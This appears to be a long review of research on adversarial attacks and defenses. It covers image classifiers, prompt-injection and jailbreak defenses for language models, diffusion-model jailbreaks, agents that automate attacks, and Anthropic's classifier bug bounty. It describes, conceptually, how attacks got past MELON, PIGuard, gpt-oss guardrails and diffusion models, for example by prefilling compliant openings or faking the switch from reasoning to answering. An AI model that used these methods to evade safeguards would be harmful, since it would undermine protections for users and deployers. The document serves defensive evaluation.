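A classifier normally reads a pixel's brightness as a number between 0 and 1. Thermometer encoding, for example, one of the seven defenses, turns that number into a row of digits that fills up with ones as the pixel gets brighter. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it is above the first six marks, from 0.1 to 0.6.

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.031, or 8 of 256 brightness levels. To decide whether to brighten or darken a pixel, the attacker calculates how a tiny change would affect the classifier's answer. Going from 0.680 to 0.681 leaves the row of digits the same, so the calculation gives zero and the attacker can't tell whether to brighten or darken the pixel. The classifier can still be fooled, because a larger change, from 0.68 to 0.71, crosses a threshold, flips a digit, and may help to change the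 answer.

The developers tested thermometer encoding with an attack they had designed for it, and the classifier still got 50% of pictures right. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to get the classifier's answers, but treated its digits as rising smoothly with brightness when they calculated which way to change each pixel. The resulting directions are slightly wrong but good enough if the attacker takes many small steps. Accuracy fell to 0%, no better than with an ordinary classifier, so all 50 points had been novelty advantage.

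The developers could have noticed the problem in their own results. When they combined the encoding with training on adversarial examples, the classifier got 80% of pictures right against an attacker with full access to it, but only 67% right on pictures that an attacker had made for a different classifier. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the full-access attack had to be flawed.

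The share of developers who tested their defenses against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and got past all of them, finding that most gave no protection.

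The developers had often tested their defenses by reusing an attack that beat an earlier defense, without adjusting it to their own. An attack reused this way is static, even if it was adapted to the earlier defense. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They contacted every team before publishing. One did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. But they chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of all published defenses would fail.

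### Adversarial training

The two ICLR defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on adversarial examples until it gets them right. The better one, by Madry and colleagues, chooses the network's settings *θ* to solve

minimize over *θ* the average of [ maximum over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ],

where *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *δ* an alteration within the permitted size, and *L* the size of the network's error. The maximum is an attack, a search for the alteration that does the most damage to the network as it currently stands. The training program then adjusts the network to withstand that alteration and searches again. The network therefore faces a newly adapted attack at every step of its training, whereas a network trained on a fixed collection only learns to resist that collection.

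Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the developers' claims for adversarial training. Under the strongest attack they tried, with the same 0.031 limit, the classifier still got 47% of pictures right. That is a real gain over 0%, although an ordinary classifier gets about 95% right when nobody is attacking it. Athalye's team also showed that the attack used in training has to be strong. When they retested adversarial training combined with thermometer encoding, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone, because the network had learned to resist a weak attack.

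Eight years later, adversarial training is still the best defense against adversarial examples, though it has never solved the problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as robust in tests but lists serious drawbacks. It scales poorly to larger models, protects only against the kind of alteration used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Other defenses have mathematical guarantees, but these typically cover only changes so small that people would fail to notice larger ones too.

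### Twelve language-model defenses

Nasr and colleagues argue that by 2025 researchers were testing language-model defenses even less well than they had tested image defenses a decade earlier. Most developers reused fixed collections of known attacks, or ran standard attack programs without adapting them. The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke deal with jailbreaks or with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to turn it from its user's task. The defenses work in four ways:

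- Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO change the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks which parts to trust, sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimized to prevent harmful answers.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate models that look for attacks in the text.
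- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defenses with four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search, and attempts by human attackers. All four involve repeatedly proposing attacks, scoring them, and revising the best ones. In reinforcement learning, the scores train an attacking model to make better proposals. In automated search, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts. For each defense, the researchers picked the kinds of attack they thought most likely to work.

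Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The researchers tested most prompt-injection defenses with automated search on AgentDojo, a test in which a model handles simulated email, calendars and chat for a user. The search was allowed up to 800 attempts in each of 80 scenarios. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%.

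With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the results were:

| Defense | Success of AgentDojo's fixed attack | Success of automated search | Median attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
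| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

In the best-known result, adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching from as low as 1% to above 95%. But the 1% comes from running Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which by itself let through only 5% of the fixed attacks. On Gemini, Spotlighting stopped almost none of the fixed attacks, so it had very little advantage to lose.

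The 95% figure doesn't hold for every model either. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting, 69% with sandwiching and 75% with no defense. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on that model, even with no defense, so a developer who tested with it would have got a perfect score for any defense.

The search also raised success against undefended Gemini from 30% to 100% (top row of the table), so much of the increase in the other rows comes from a better attack, as with the weakly tested detectors in 2017. PIGuard, the clearest example, lowered the success of the fixed attack by 30 points, from 30% to 0%, and the success of the search by 29 points, from 100% to 71%. The reduction in points barely changed, but the share of otherwise successful attacks that PIGuard stopped fell from 100% to 29%. The share is more useful to someone who expects capable attackers,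 since such attackers will use the search.

PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their modest benefit if adjusted to raise fewer false alarms.

Some defenses increased the number of attempts attackers needed. PIGuard raised the median from 13 to 46, and MetaSecAlign raised it from 14 to 37 compared with the Llama model it is based on. These medians exclude scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the extra work. But an automated attacker can easily make a few dozen attempts.

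### What secrecy was worth to MELON

MELON runs a model twice. In the normal run, the model works on the user's request and MELON records the model's actions, such as sending an email. In the other run, MELON replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarize the material the model has read. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the instruction to take it must have come from the material and not from the user, so MELON reports an attack.

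Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on Llama 3.3 70B with and without information about how it works. Without that information, their search succeeded 76% of the time and happened to find instructions that the model followed in MELON's normal run but not in its other run. With MELON's paper and code, the search quickly began producing instructions that took effect only in the normal run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

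The search always succeeded against the same model without a defense, so MELON stopped 24% of attacks when the attacker did not know its design and 5% when the attacker did. Secrecy therefore accounted for 19 of those 24 points, or about four-fifths of MELON's protection against this attacker. The exact share is uncertain, because with 80 scenarios chance alone could move the 19-point difference by about ten points either way, and the search results also varied a lot from run to run.

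Secrecy helped the 2017 detector of altered digits far more, since attackers who did not know about it failed 98.5% of the time and those with a copy always succeeded. The main reason is probably that the uninformed attackers never got to test their pictures on the detector. The search used against MELON could make repeated attempts and use the results, which provided much of the information needed without knowledge of the design. This fits Swire's argument that secrecy helps little when attackers can easily test a system.

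MELON's developers had published its design, so the only thing its owners could have kept secret was that they used it.

### People against automated search

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants did not know which model they were attacking or that it might have a defense. They still found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

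People and the automated search attacked the same 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the search. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect the search would also do much better if they ran it several times.

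The contest's attack success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per challenge or per attempt. People eventually beat every challenge, but most of their attempts failed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, MELON lowered the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, so each success took nearly 30 times as many tries. On GPT-5 with little reasoning, though, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

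Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). A filter can hardly make a model easier to fool, so participants probably put different amounts of effort into the two versions, or reused attacks that had worked on one against the other. Success rates per submission are therefore a poor measure of how much work a defense adds for attackers.

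### What the retests leave out

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attacker's resources, so their results don't show how long each defense would last. Publication dates don't show this either. Spotlighting came out in March 2024 and MetaSecAlign in July 2025, and the team reported breaking both in October 2025, 19 months and three months later respectively. Spotlighting was no stronger than MetaSecAlign, and the intervals differ only because of when the team decided to run its tests. A survival half-life calculated from such dates would reflect when researchers took an interest in each defense.

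The twelve defenses Nasr and colleagues tested also did not include any like CaMeL, which makes a model plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material. These designs were the most likely to have survived, because in most of the study's scenarios the hidden instructions would arrive too late to change the plan, so an attack would be certain to fail. Nasr and colleagues point out, however, that such defenses suit only some tasks and make the system noticeably less useful.

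Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field judges defenses too harshly. An attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favorable conditions, while a defense has to work on many models, against attackers who adapt, without making the system less useful. Zhang also counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers in the bibliographies of 16 research reviews. The imbalance is modest and depends on the choice of reviews, since the most lopsided ones each cover a particular kind of attack.

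The complaint about favorable conditions is less convincing for these retests, because the researchers mostly used the developers' own tests and assumptions about the attacker. But Zhang has a point about the uneven standard. Calling all twelve defenses "broken" hides the difference between PIGuard, which still stopped 29% of the search's attacks on Gemini, and Spotlighting, which stopped 1%. Nasr and colleagues themselves think filters are worth having because they block unsophisticated attackers.

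### Defenses that kept some of their effect

Researchers have since found defenses that do better. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten prompt-injection defenses with an automated attacker that did not know which defense it faced and could see only whether each attempt succeeded. Five of the ten had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but the automated attacker got through four of those five much more often. The success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28%.

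The exception was Progent, which limits what actions a model may take. Defenses of this kind don't have to recognize an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it. But they depend on the user's request being specific. If a user asks a model to pay a particular bill to a particular account, the defense can block everything else, but if the user asks it to do whatever an email says, almost any action could be legitimate. Across the defenses they tested, Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on such open-ended requests.

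PIGuard's 28% here is much lower than the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reported. The two tests used different models and also gave attackers different information. In the earlier test, the attacker's search received PIGuard's confidence score after every attempt and could use it to measure progress. Hiding that score may make attacks harder, and Cylance's owners could have done the same with the scores in its logs.

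Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, built a defense that changes as people attack it. After each task, a judge model checks whether an attack succeeded. If it did, another step turns the failure into a general rule, and the system adds the most relevant rules to the model's instructions in later tasks. The researchers tested it with two automated jailbreak programs that revise their requests after seeing the responses. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, attack success was:

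| Defense | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, cut the success rate of plain harmful requests on the same model from 26% to 3%, but it did little against programs that kept rewording the requests. The new defense was much more effective against these programs. It helped less on Kimi K3, where the two programs were less successful to begin with, lowering their success rates from 19% to 10% and from 28% to 11%.

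The defense's own developers produced these results using existing attack programs. Those programs adapt by trial and error, but nobody designed them to attack a defense that learns. An attacker who knew the design might try to fool the judge so that the system never recorded the failure, or to fill the system's memory with bad rules. Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers planted false experiences in the memories of other self-improving systems. Until someone tests this defense against such attacks, it is hard to say how much of the improvement will last.

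Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tried to break their own defense and succeeded. The defense guards against attackers who plant false documents in systems that look up documents before answering. One check screens documents as they arrive, another ranks them by how trustworthy they seem, and a third compares answers from three language models. Together, the checks reduced the success rate of an existing attack from 79% to 1%.

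The researchers then changed only the formatting of the false documents, and the screening missed all 500 of them. Even with the other two checks in place, attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defense. All three language models read the same documents, so when most of those were false, the models agreed on the same wrong answer. Adding layers to a defense helps much less when one trick can get past all of them.

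The result was milder in *ACIArena* (2026), a test of systems in which several AI agents work together. Attacks optimized against a defense called ACI-Sentinel succeeded 37%, 13% and 10% of the time on three such systems, up from 7%, 3% and 0%. Judging by the percentages, each system had only about 30 trials, so the last increase may amount to three successful attacks.

### AI agents that break defenses

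In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because every defense needs its own. Retesting each defense therefore took time from skilled people, which limited how many anyone would retest.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could break defenses against adversarial examples. Each agent received a defense's description and code and had to write a program that produced images to fool it. Of the 75 defenses, 51 were in their original research code and 24 had been rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to understand.

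The best agent on the course versions broke 75% of them but only 13% of the originals. Another agent broke 54% of the course versions and 21% of the originals. The course versions were also real published defenses, so much of the gap probably comes from the originals' untidy code, which gave them temporary protection, and only against agents that were bad at reading it. Agents did not do significantly better when the researchers gave them the published paper that had broken a defense.

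Many other defenses have not been retested because their code does not run, so the lack of a successful attack is not evidence that they work. Carlini and colleagues found 211 papers with suitable defenses and public code, but could run the defenses from only 46. Most of the rest depended on outdated software or lacked instructions.

Those scores are for models from early 2025, and agents have since begun inventing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents such as Claude Code a library of existing attacks on language models, the results of each, and a program for testing new ones within a fixed computing budget. The agents worked without human help and could build on their earlier inventions. They produced methods that beat more than 30 existing ones.

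Some of these methods, which the agents developed on unrelated models using randomly chosen target text, also succeeded in prompt injection against MetaSecAlign. They need access to a model's internal workings, so an attacker can't apply them directly to a model that a company runs on its own servers. AutoDojo's attacker doesn't need that access. It makes a small number of attempts, and before each one it uses a language model to reason about why the earlier attempts failed and what kind of defense is probably running.

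*Claudini* proposes that developers treat this kind of automated research as the minimum test for a new defense. Attackers can run the same programs, so a developer who skips the test mostly leaves it to them. Defensive distillation lasted eight months, until two researchers published an attack on it. A defense published today may get the same scrutiny as soon as someone pays for the computing.

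## Diffusion language models and jailbreaks built for older models

A system can resist attacks because it works differently from the systems attackers are used to, even if no one designed a defense. Most published jailbreaks target language models that write from left to right. In February 2025, researchers published LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in its answer in no fixed order. It performed about as well as left-to-right models of its size, and several well-known jailbreaks hardly worked on it.

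### How a diffusion language model writes

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, predicting each one from the request and the tokens it has already written. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. On each pass it predicts a token for every blank, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and leaves the rest blank for the next pass. If the answer is 128 tokens long and the model takes 32 passes, it fills in an average of four tokens per pass. Each prediction draws on the text on both sides of the blank, so the end of an answer can affect its beginning.

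Many jailbreaks for ordinary models work by making the model begin its response by agreeing to help. What it writes next has to follow from that opening, so it seldom goes on to refuse. The standard optimization attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for text that makes such an opening more likely when added to a request. But a diffusion model doesn't necessarily settle its opening first. If it has already fixed words of refusal later in the response, the opening has to fit them.

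GCG's progress is also harder to measure on a diffusion model. On an ordinary model, GCG can calculate the probability of the target opening of the response in a single run. On LLaDA, it has to blank out random parts of the text and average the results of many runs, and LLaDA's developers recommend 128. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, tried the attack on 50 harmful requests and found the scores erratic and misleading. In one example with ten candidate prompts, the only one that worked had the third-worst score. They had little computing power and cut their searches short, so a longer search might do better. Still, the attack failed at least partly because misleading scores guided its search. Attacks on image defenses with obfuscated gradients failed for a similar reason.

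### Robust or merely incompatible

In July 2025, five months after LLaDA, two teams published attacks made for the new design. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked in *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* whether these models were robust or just incompatible with the old attacks. On the version of LLaDA trained to follow instructions, plain harmful requests succeeded 6% of the time and GCG 2%. When they wrote a compliant opening into the blank answer, success rose to 70%. So a compliant opening still worked on LLaDA, but GCG could not get the model to produce one.

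The paper's own attack, PAD, places a few neutral words at several points in the blank answer, and it succeeded 86% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 97% is for another model, MMaDA, which complied with 48% of harmful requests even without an attack.

The other attack, DIJA, gives the model a partly written text and has it fill the gaps, without disguising the harmful request. Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Devil Behind the Mask* that the model generates additions to fit the surrounding text, which it can't change.

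Both attacks require the attacker to write into the model's answer as well as send the model a message. Anyone who downloads LLaDA can do that, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can prevent it.

### An attack that needs only a message

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tested attacks that require only sending a message and reading the reply. It used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. DIJA, which needs more access, is in the bottom row for comparison.

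| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| PAIR | 18% | 16% | 8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 12% | 16% | 5% |
| ReNeLLM | 63% | 64% | 11% |
| Context nesting | 86% | 87% | 33% |
| DIJA | 81% | 82% | 90% |

PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, two automated attacks developed on ordinary models, did little better on LLaDA than asking directly. ReNeLLM, also made for ordinary models, rewords a harmful request and places it inside a larger, harmless-looking task. When He et al. used only the rewording, its success rate on LLaDA fell from 63% to 9%, so most of the attack's success depended on the surrounding task. They dropped the rewording, added more kinds of task, and called the result context nesting. It doesn't require a second model to write the attacks or repeated attempts.

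ReNeLLM is older than LLaDA, so it is a static attack against that model, and it already worked. Testing LLaDA with only PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo would have given a highest success rate of 18%. Adding ReNeLLM would have raised it to 63%, and context nesting raised it to 86%. The choice of old attacks therefore accounts for 45 of the 68 points between 18% and 86%, and adapting one of them accounts for the other 23. Adaptation accounts for a much larger share of the increase on Dream, where PAIR reached 8%, ReNeLLM 11%, and context nesting 33%.

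How successes are counted matters about as much as which attack is used. PAIR's success rate on LLaDA was 66% when any answer containing none of a list of stock refusal phrases counted as a success, but 18% when GPT-4o judged whether the answer was harmful. Evidently, many answers weren't refusals but weren't harmful either.

Dream resists harmful messages fairly well, as its 33% shows, but it offers almost no resistance to an attacker who can write part of its answer. DIJA, which works this way, got 90% on it.

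He and colleagues also tried context nesting on Gemini Diffusion, Google's experimental diffusion model. It had no public programming interface, so they entered ten prompts by hand and got unsafe answers to five. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%.

In a separate test on LLaDA-1.5, GCG succeeded 16% of the time, compared with about 50% in earlier work on an ordinary model, Llama-3-8B. To make the comparison fair, the test forced LLaDA-1.5 to fill in its answer strictly from left to right, so the low success rate there can't be due to the model's freedom to do so in any order.

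### The "safety blessing" argument

He and colleagues call the resistance to older attacks a "safety blessing" and argue that it comes from the repeated passes. They define the risk at any point as the probability that the text is not in a set of safe texts. They then assume that each pass multiplies this risk by at most some factor α, which is below 1. If α is the same for every pass, then after *n* passes

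remaining risk ≤ starting risk × α^*n*.

If α is 0.9, the 32 passes used in the tests leave at most 3.4% of the starting risk. At 0.99 they can leave 72%, and at 0.9999 they can leave 99.7%, so an α just below 1 is of little practical use. α also has to stay well below 1 for every attack, because an attacker can choose the one that keeps it highest.

Nobody has proved that α behaves this way, and He and colleagues present it as a simplifying assumption. To estimate α, they sampled answers at each pass, counted the share that contained no stock safety phrase, and divided that share by the previous pass's share. The product of the α values was well below 1 for GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. For ReNeLLM and context nesting it stayed close to 1, meaning that the passes removed almost none of the risk. The adapted attack therefore violates the assumption, so the argument's guarantee does not hold.

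The estimate also makes the explanation partly circular. Suppose the measured risk falls from 80% to 60% and then to 30%. The two α values are 0.75 and 0.5, and their product is 0.375, which is 30% divided by 80% because the risks in between cancel out. A low product means that the risk was lower at the end than at the start, which is nearly the same as saying that the attack failed and doesn't explain why it did.

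One of the paper's results fits the argument poorly. According to an appendix, the risk falls steadily on the original LLaDA under all four older attacks, including ReNeLLM, yet ReNeLLM succeeded against that model 63% of the time.

Other researchers have found that later passes often don't correct early mistakes. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025, *DiffuGuard*) fixed a few compliant words at the start of LLaDA's answers, which raised the success rate of harmful requests by about 77 points. When they inserted a word of refusal instead, inserting it earlier helped more. Once the model has fixed a word, all its later guesses have to fit that word. He and colleagues did see compliant words appear in early passes and later give way to a refusal, but these may have been provisional guesses that the model had not yet fixed. If so, extra passes help only against attacks that fail to get a harmful word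 fixed early.

Wen and colleagues had even argued that the new design makes models less safe. They reasoned that an ordinary model can detect where its answer is heading and stop, while a diffusion model fills many gaps at once and has less chance to intervene. Each team's theory fits the attacks that team was trying to explain, but a developer in early 2025 could not have used either theory to predict how well the next attack would work.

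### Later attacks and conflicting figures

Developers have since made diffusion models that resist the 2025 attacks, such as LLaDA-2.0-mini, described in a December 2025 paper. *MaskForge* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) reports that on JailbreakBench, PAD succeeded against this model only 8% of the time and DIJA 29%. The study also introduced an adaptive attack, likewise called MaskForge, that succeeded 77% of the time. The attack keeps a library of text structures that have worked before, picks the most promising one for each request, and adds new ones as it succeeds.

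MaskForge needs only a small open model, with four billion parameters, to write its attacks. It tries up to three structures per request, with up to three retries when they fail. Building the library takes many more attempts, but an attacker can then reuse it. With the library frozen, MaskForge still succeeded on 74% of a new set of requests to LLaDA-2.0-mini.

AutoDAN, an attack for ordinary models and a forerunner of AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded against LLaDA-2.0-mini 51% of the time, much more often than PAD or DIJA. This newer model's resistance to PAD and DIJA may therefore be largely specific to those two attacks.

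He and colleagues class DIJA and PAD with attacks that need access to a model's workings. Ma and colleagues treat them as attacks that need no special access, and point out that commercial diffusion models already let customers supply a form for the model to fill in. If attackers can misuse such forms, keeping a model on a company's own servers protects it less than one might expect.

The cleanest measurement of what adaptation adds comes from Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, published in October. They tested AutoDAN on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, both unchanged and adapted for diffusion models:

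| Model | AutoDAN unchanged | AutoDAN adapted |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 11.5% | 76.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.5% | 76.5% |
| Dream | 6.5% | 76.5% |
| MMaDA | 0.8% | 61.3% |

Nearly all the protection these models seemed to have against AutoDAN existed only because AutoDAN was built for older models. The adapted attack shows that the diffusion models' refusals are weak. It doesn't show that an attacker gains much by getting past them, because it starts from a harmful answer that AutoDAN has already obtained from an ordinary model.

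Studies disagree about how well the old attacks work on diffusion models without modification. On LLaDA with JailbreakBench, Gan and colleagues report a success rate of 18% for unchanged AutoDAN, while Ma and colleagues report 82% and say that older attacks can work on diffusion models. If the 82% is right, LLaDA never had much of an advantage against AutoDAN. The two teams used different models as judges and may have run the attack differently.

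Some of the successes Ma and colleagues counted also produced answers with little harmful content. PAIR succeeded on 67% of requests to LLaDA, but the answers it elicited scored only 1.3 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. AutoDAN's scored 3.6 and MaskForge's 4.9. Because these differences are so large, comparing two attacks within one study is safer than comparing one attack across studies.

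Diffusion language models had also attracted little attention from attackers. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, June 2026), a survey, lists only four papers that attack them, sixteen months after LLaDA appeared. The survey may omit some, since such attacks were not its main subject. Even so, the five months between LLaDA and the first attacks designed for it mostly reflect how soon a few researchers took an interest.

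### Defenses made for diffusion models

DiffuGuard, a defense Li and colleagues published in September 2025, changes how a model fills in its blanks and requires no retraining. In the early passes, it adds some randomness to which guesses the model keeps, so that a slightly less confident refusal can sometimes be kept over a confident harmful guess. It also compares the model's internal state for the whole prompt with its state for the harmful request alone. If the two differ too much, DiffuGuard blanks out part of the first block of text and makes the model fill it in again with different words.

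Across four models and six sets of attacks, DiffuGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. Adding a written reminder to behave safely lowered it further to 14.7%, the figure in the paper's abstract. The two together cut the success rate of PAD and DIJA from 96.8% to 27.9%.

All of these attacks existed before DiffuGuard, and the researchers did not try to design one against it. An attacker who knew the design might try to make the harmful request harder to separate from the text around it, since the defense has to separate them to make its comparison. *DiffuGuard* also came out five months before context nesting. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a later defense that also leaves the model unchanged, again used existing attacks for its tests.

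A2D, another defense from September 2025, trains a model to refuse at any point in its answer, whatever order it fills in the blanks. Ma and colleagues, who regard it as the strongest published defense for these models, tested it on Dream. They had to train their own copy, which may have been weaker than the original. The copy cut PAD's success rate from 66% to 30% and DIJA's from 79% to 26%, but MaskForge still succeeded 85% of the time. A test with only PAD and DIJA would have made the copy look like a substantial improvement.

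Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, tried to build a detector that would also constrain future attacks. Before the model has fixed any words, the detector compares how likely the model is to use words of refusal and words of compliance. This separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones with a score of 0.86 on LLaDA and 0.90 on Dream, where guessing would score 0.5. For DIJA, the scores are 0.23 and 0.15, worse than guessing, because its prompts make the model look even readier to comply than harmless requests do.

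The detector therefore also measures how fast the model's guesses change from pass to pass. Bach and colleagues prove that any attack that pushes an answer from the safe valley into the harmful one must cause at least a minimum amount of change. If the model starts twice as far from the ridge and ends twice as far beyond it, that minimum is four times as large. They conclude that an attack must be detectable either at the start or as the answer crosses the ridge. When they varied the settings of known attacks, every version that escaped detection also failed to produce harmful content.

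The proof applies only to answers that start on the safe side. If an attack makes the model lean toward compliance from the first pass, the answer never crosses from safe to unsafe, and the detector's first check can miss it, as it misses DIJA. Context nesting may work this way, since He and colleagues found that the risk stayed high from the first pass to the last. The detector's main tests covered PAD, DIJA and an attack that intervenes partway through the answer, but not context nesting or MaskForge. Until someone tests the detector against those two, its results are evidence only about the attacks of 2025.

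### Reasoning-based guardrails

Reasoning-based guardrails for ordinary left-to-right models also looked strong at first. A model with such a guardrail reasons about whether a request breaks its safety rules before answering. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, use this method and refused nearly all harmful requests in earlier tests. Existing attacks, including GCG and forced openings, failed, worked only occasionally, or took a lot of computation to produce poor answers.

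Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, instead attacked the point where the model stops reasoning and starts to answer. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on gpt-oss, across five collections totaling 1,883 harmful requests. The simplest attacks needed no training data and almost no computing power.

GCG had failed on these models largely because it tries to produce a compliant opening, while a model with this guardrail reasons before it opens its answer. When Chen and colleagues aimed the same kind of search at the switch from reasoning to answering, it could get past the guardrail, and little else then stopped the models from complying.

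Chen and colleagues still consider reasoning-based guardrails necessary, but want developers to make the switch harder to fake and to train models to refuse even when the reasoning fails. These changes can help only future models, because OpenAI can't patch the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. An attack that works on those copies will keep working.

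## Jailbreak filters on deployed models under sustained attack

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change its defenses at any time, unlike the developer of a downloadable model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented defenses for hosted models. They are separate models that check what users send to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and what Claude writes back, and they block content such as help with making a chemical weapon. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several successive versions and has published the results.

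### How the classifiers learn what to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on examples generated from a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The list allows an explanation of the properties of household chemicals, for instance, but not instructions for purifying restricted ones. A language model without safety training wrote many requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added harmless requests so that the classifiers would learn not to block ordinary users. When a new threat appears, developers can revise the list and generate new training examples.

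One classifier reads the user's message. Another reads Claude's answer and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system cuts the answer off.

The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues define as methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of requests in a field and produce detailed, specific answers. A novice trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works on one question in five would be of limited use.

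### The research prototype

Anthropic recruited its first attackers through HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs that pay outsiders to report flaws. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants and explained the system's design to them. Their task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if a grading program found that it had at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards.

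About 183 people took an active part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants together spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report answered more than five questions, though the best participant answered six across several reports.

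Some of these partial successes came from weaknesses in the grading. Participants reworded questions until they were almost harmless, or got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that still worked on models without classifiers. One report that looked universal at first relied on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

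Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's record to estimate how much help a real attacker would get. If the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The estimate assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, but in the bounty program only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. Sharma and colleagues present the estimate only as an illustration.

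The prototype was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers therefore built a version with smaller classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Some of those prompts targeted classifiers in general, but nobody revised them after seeing how this version responded.

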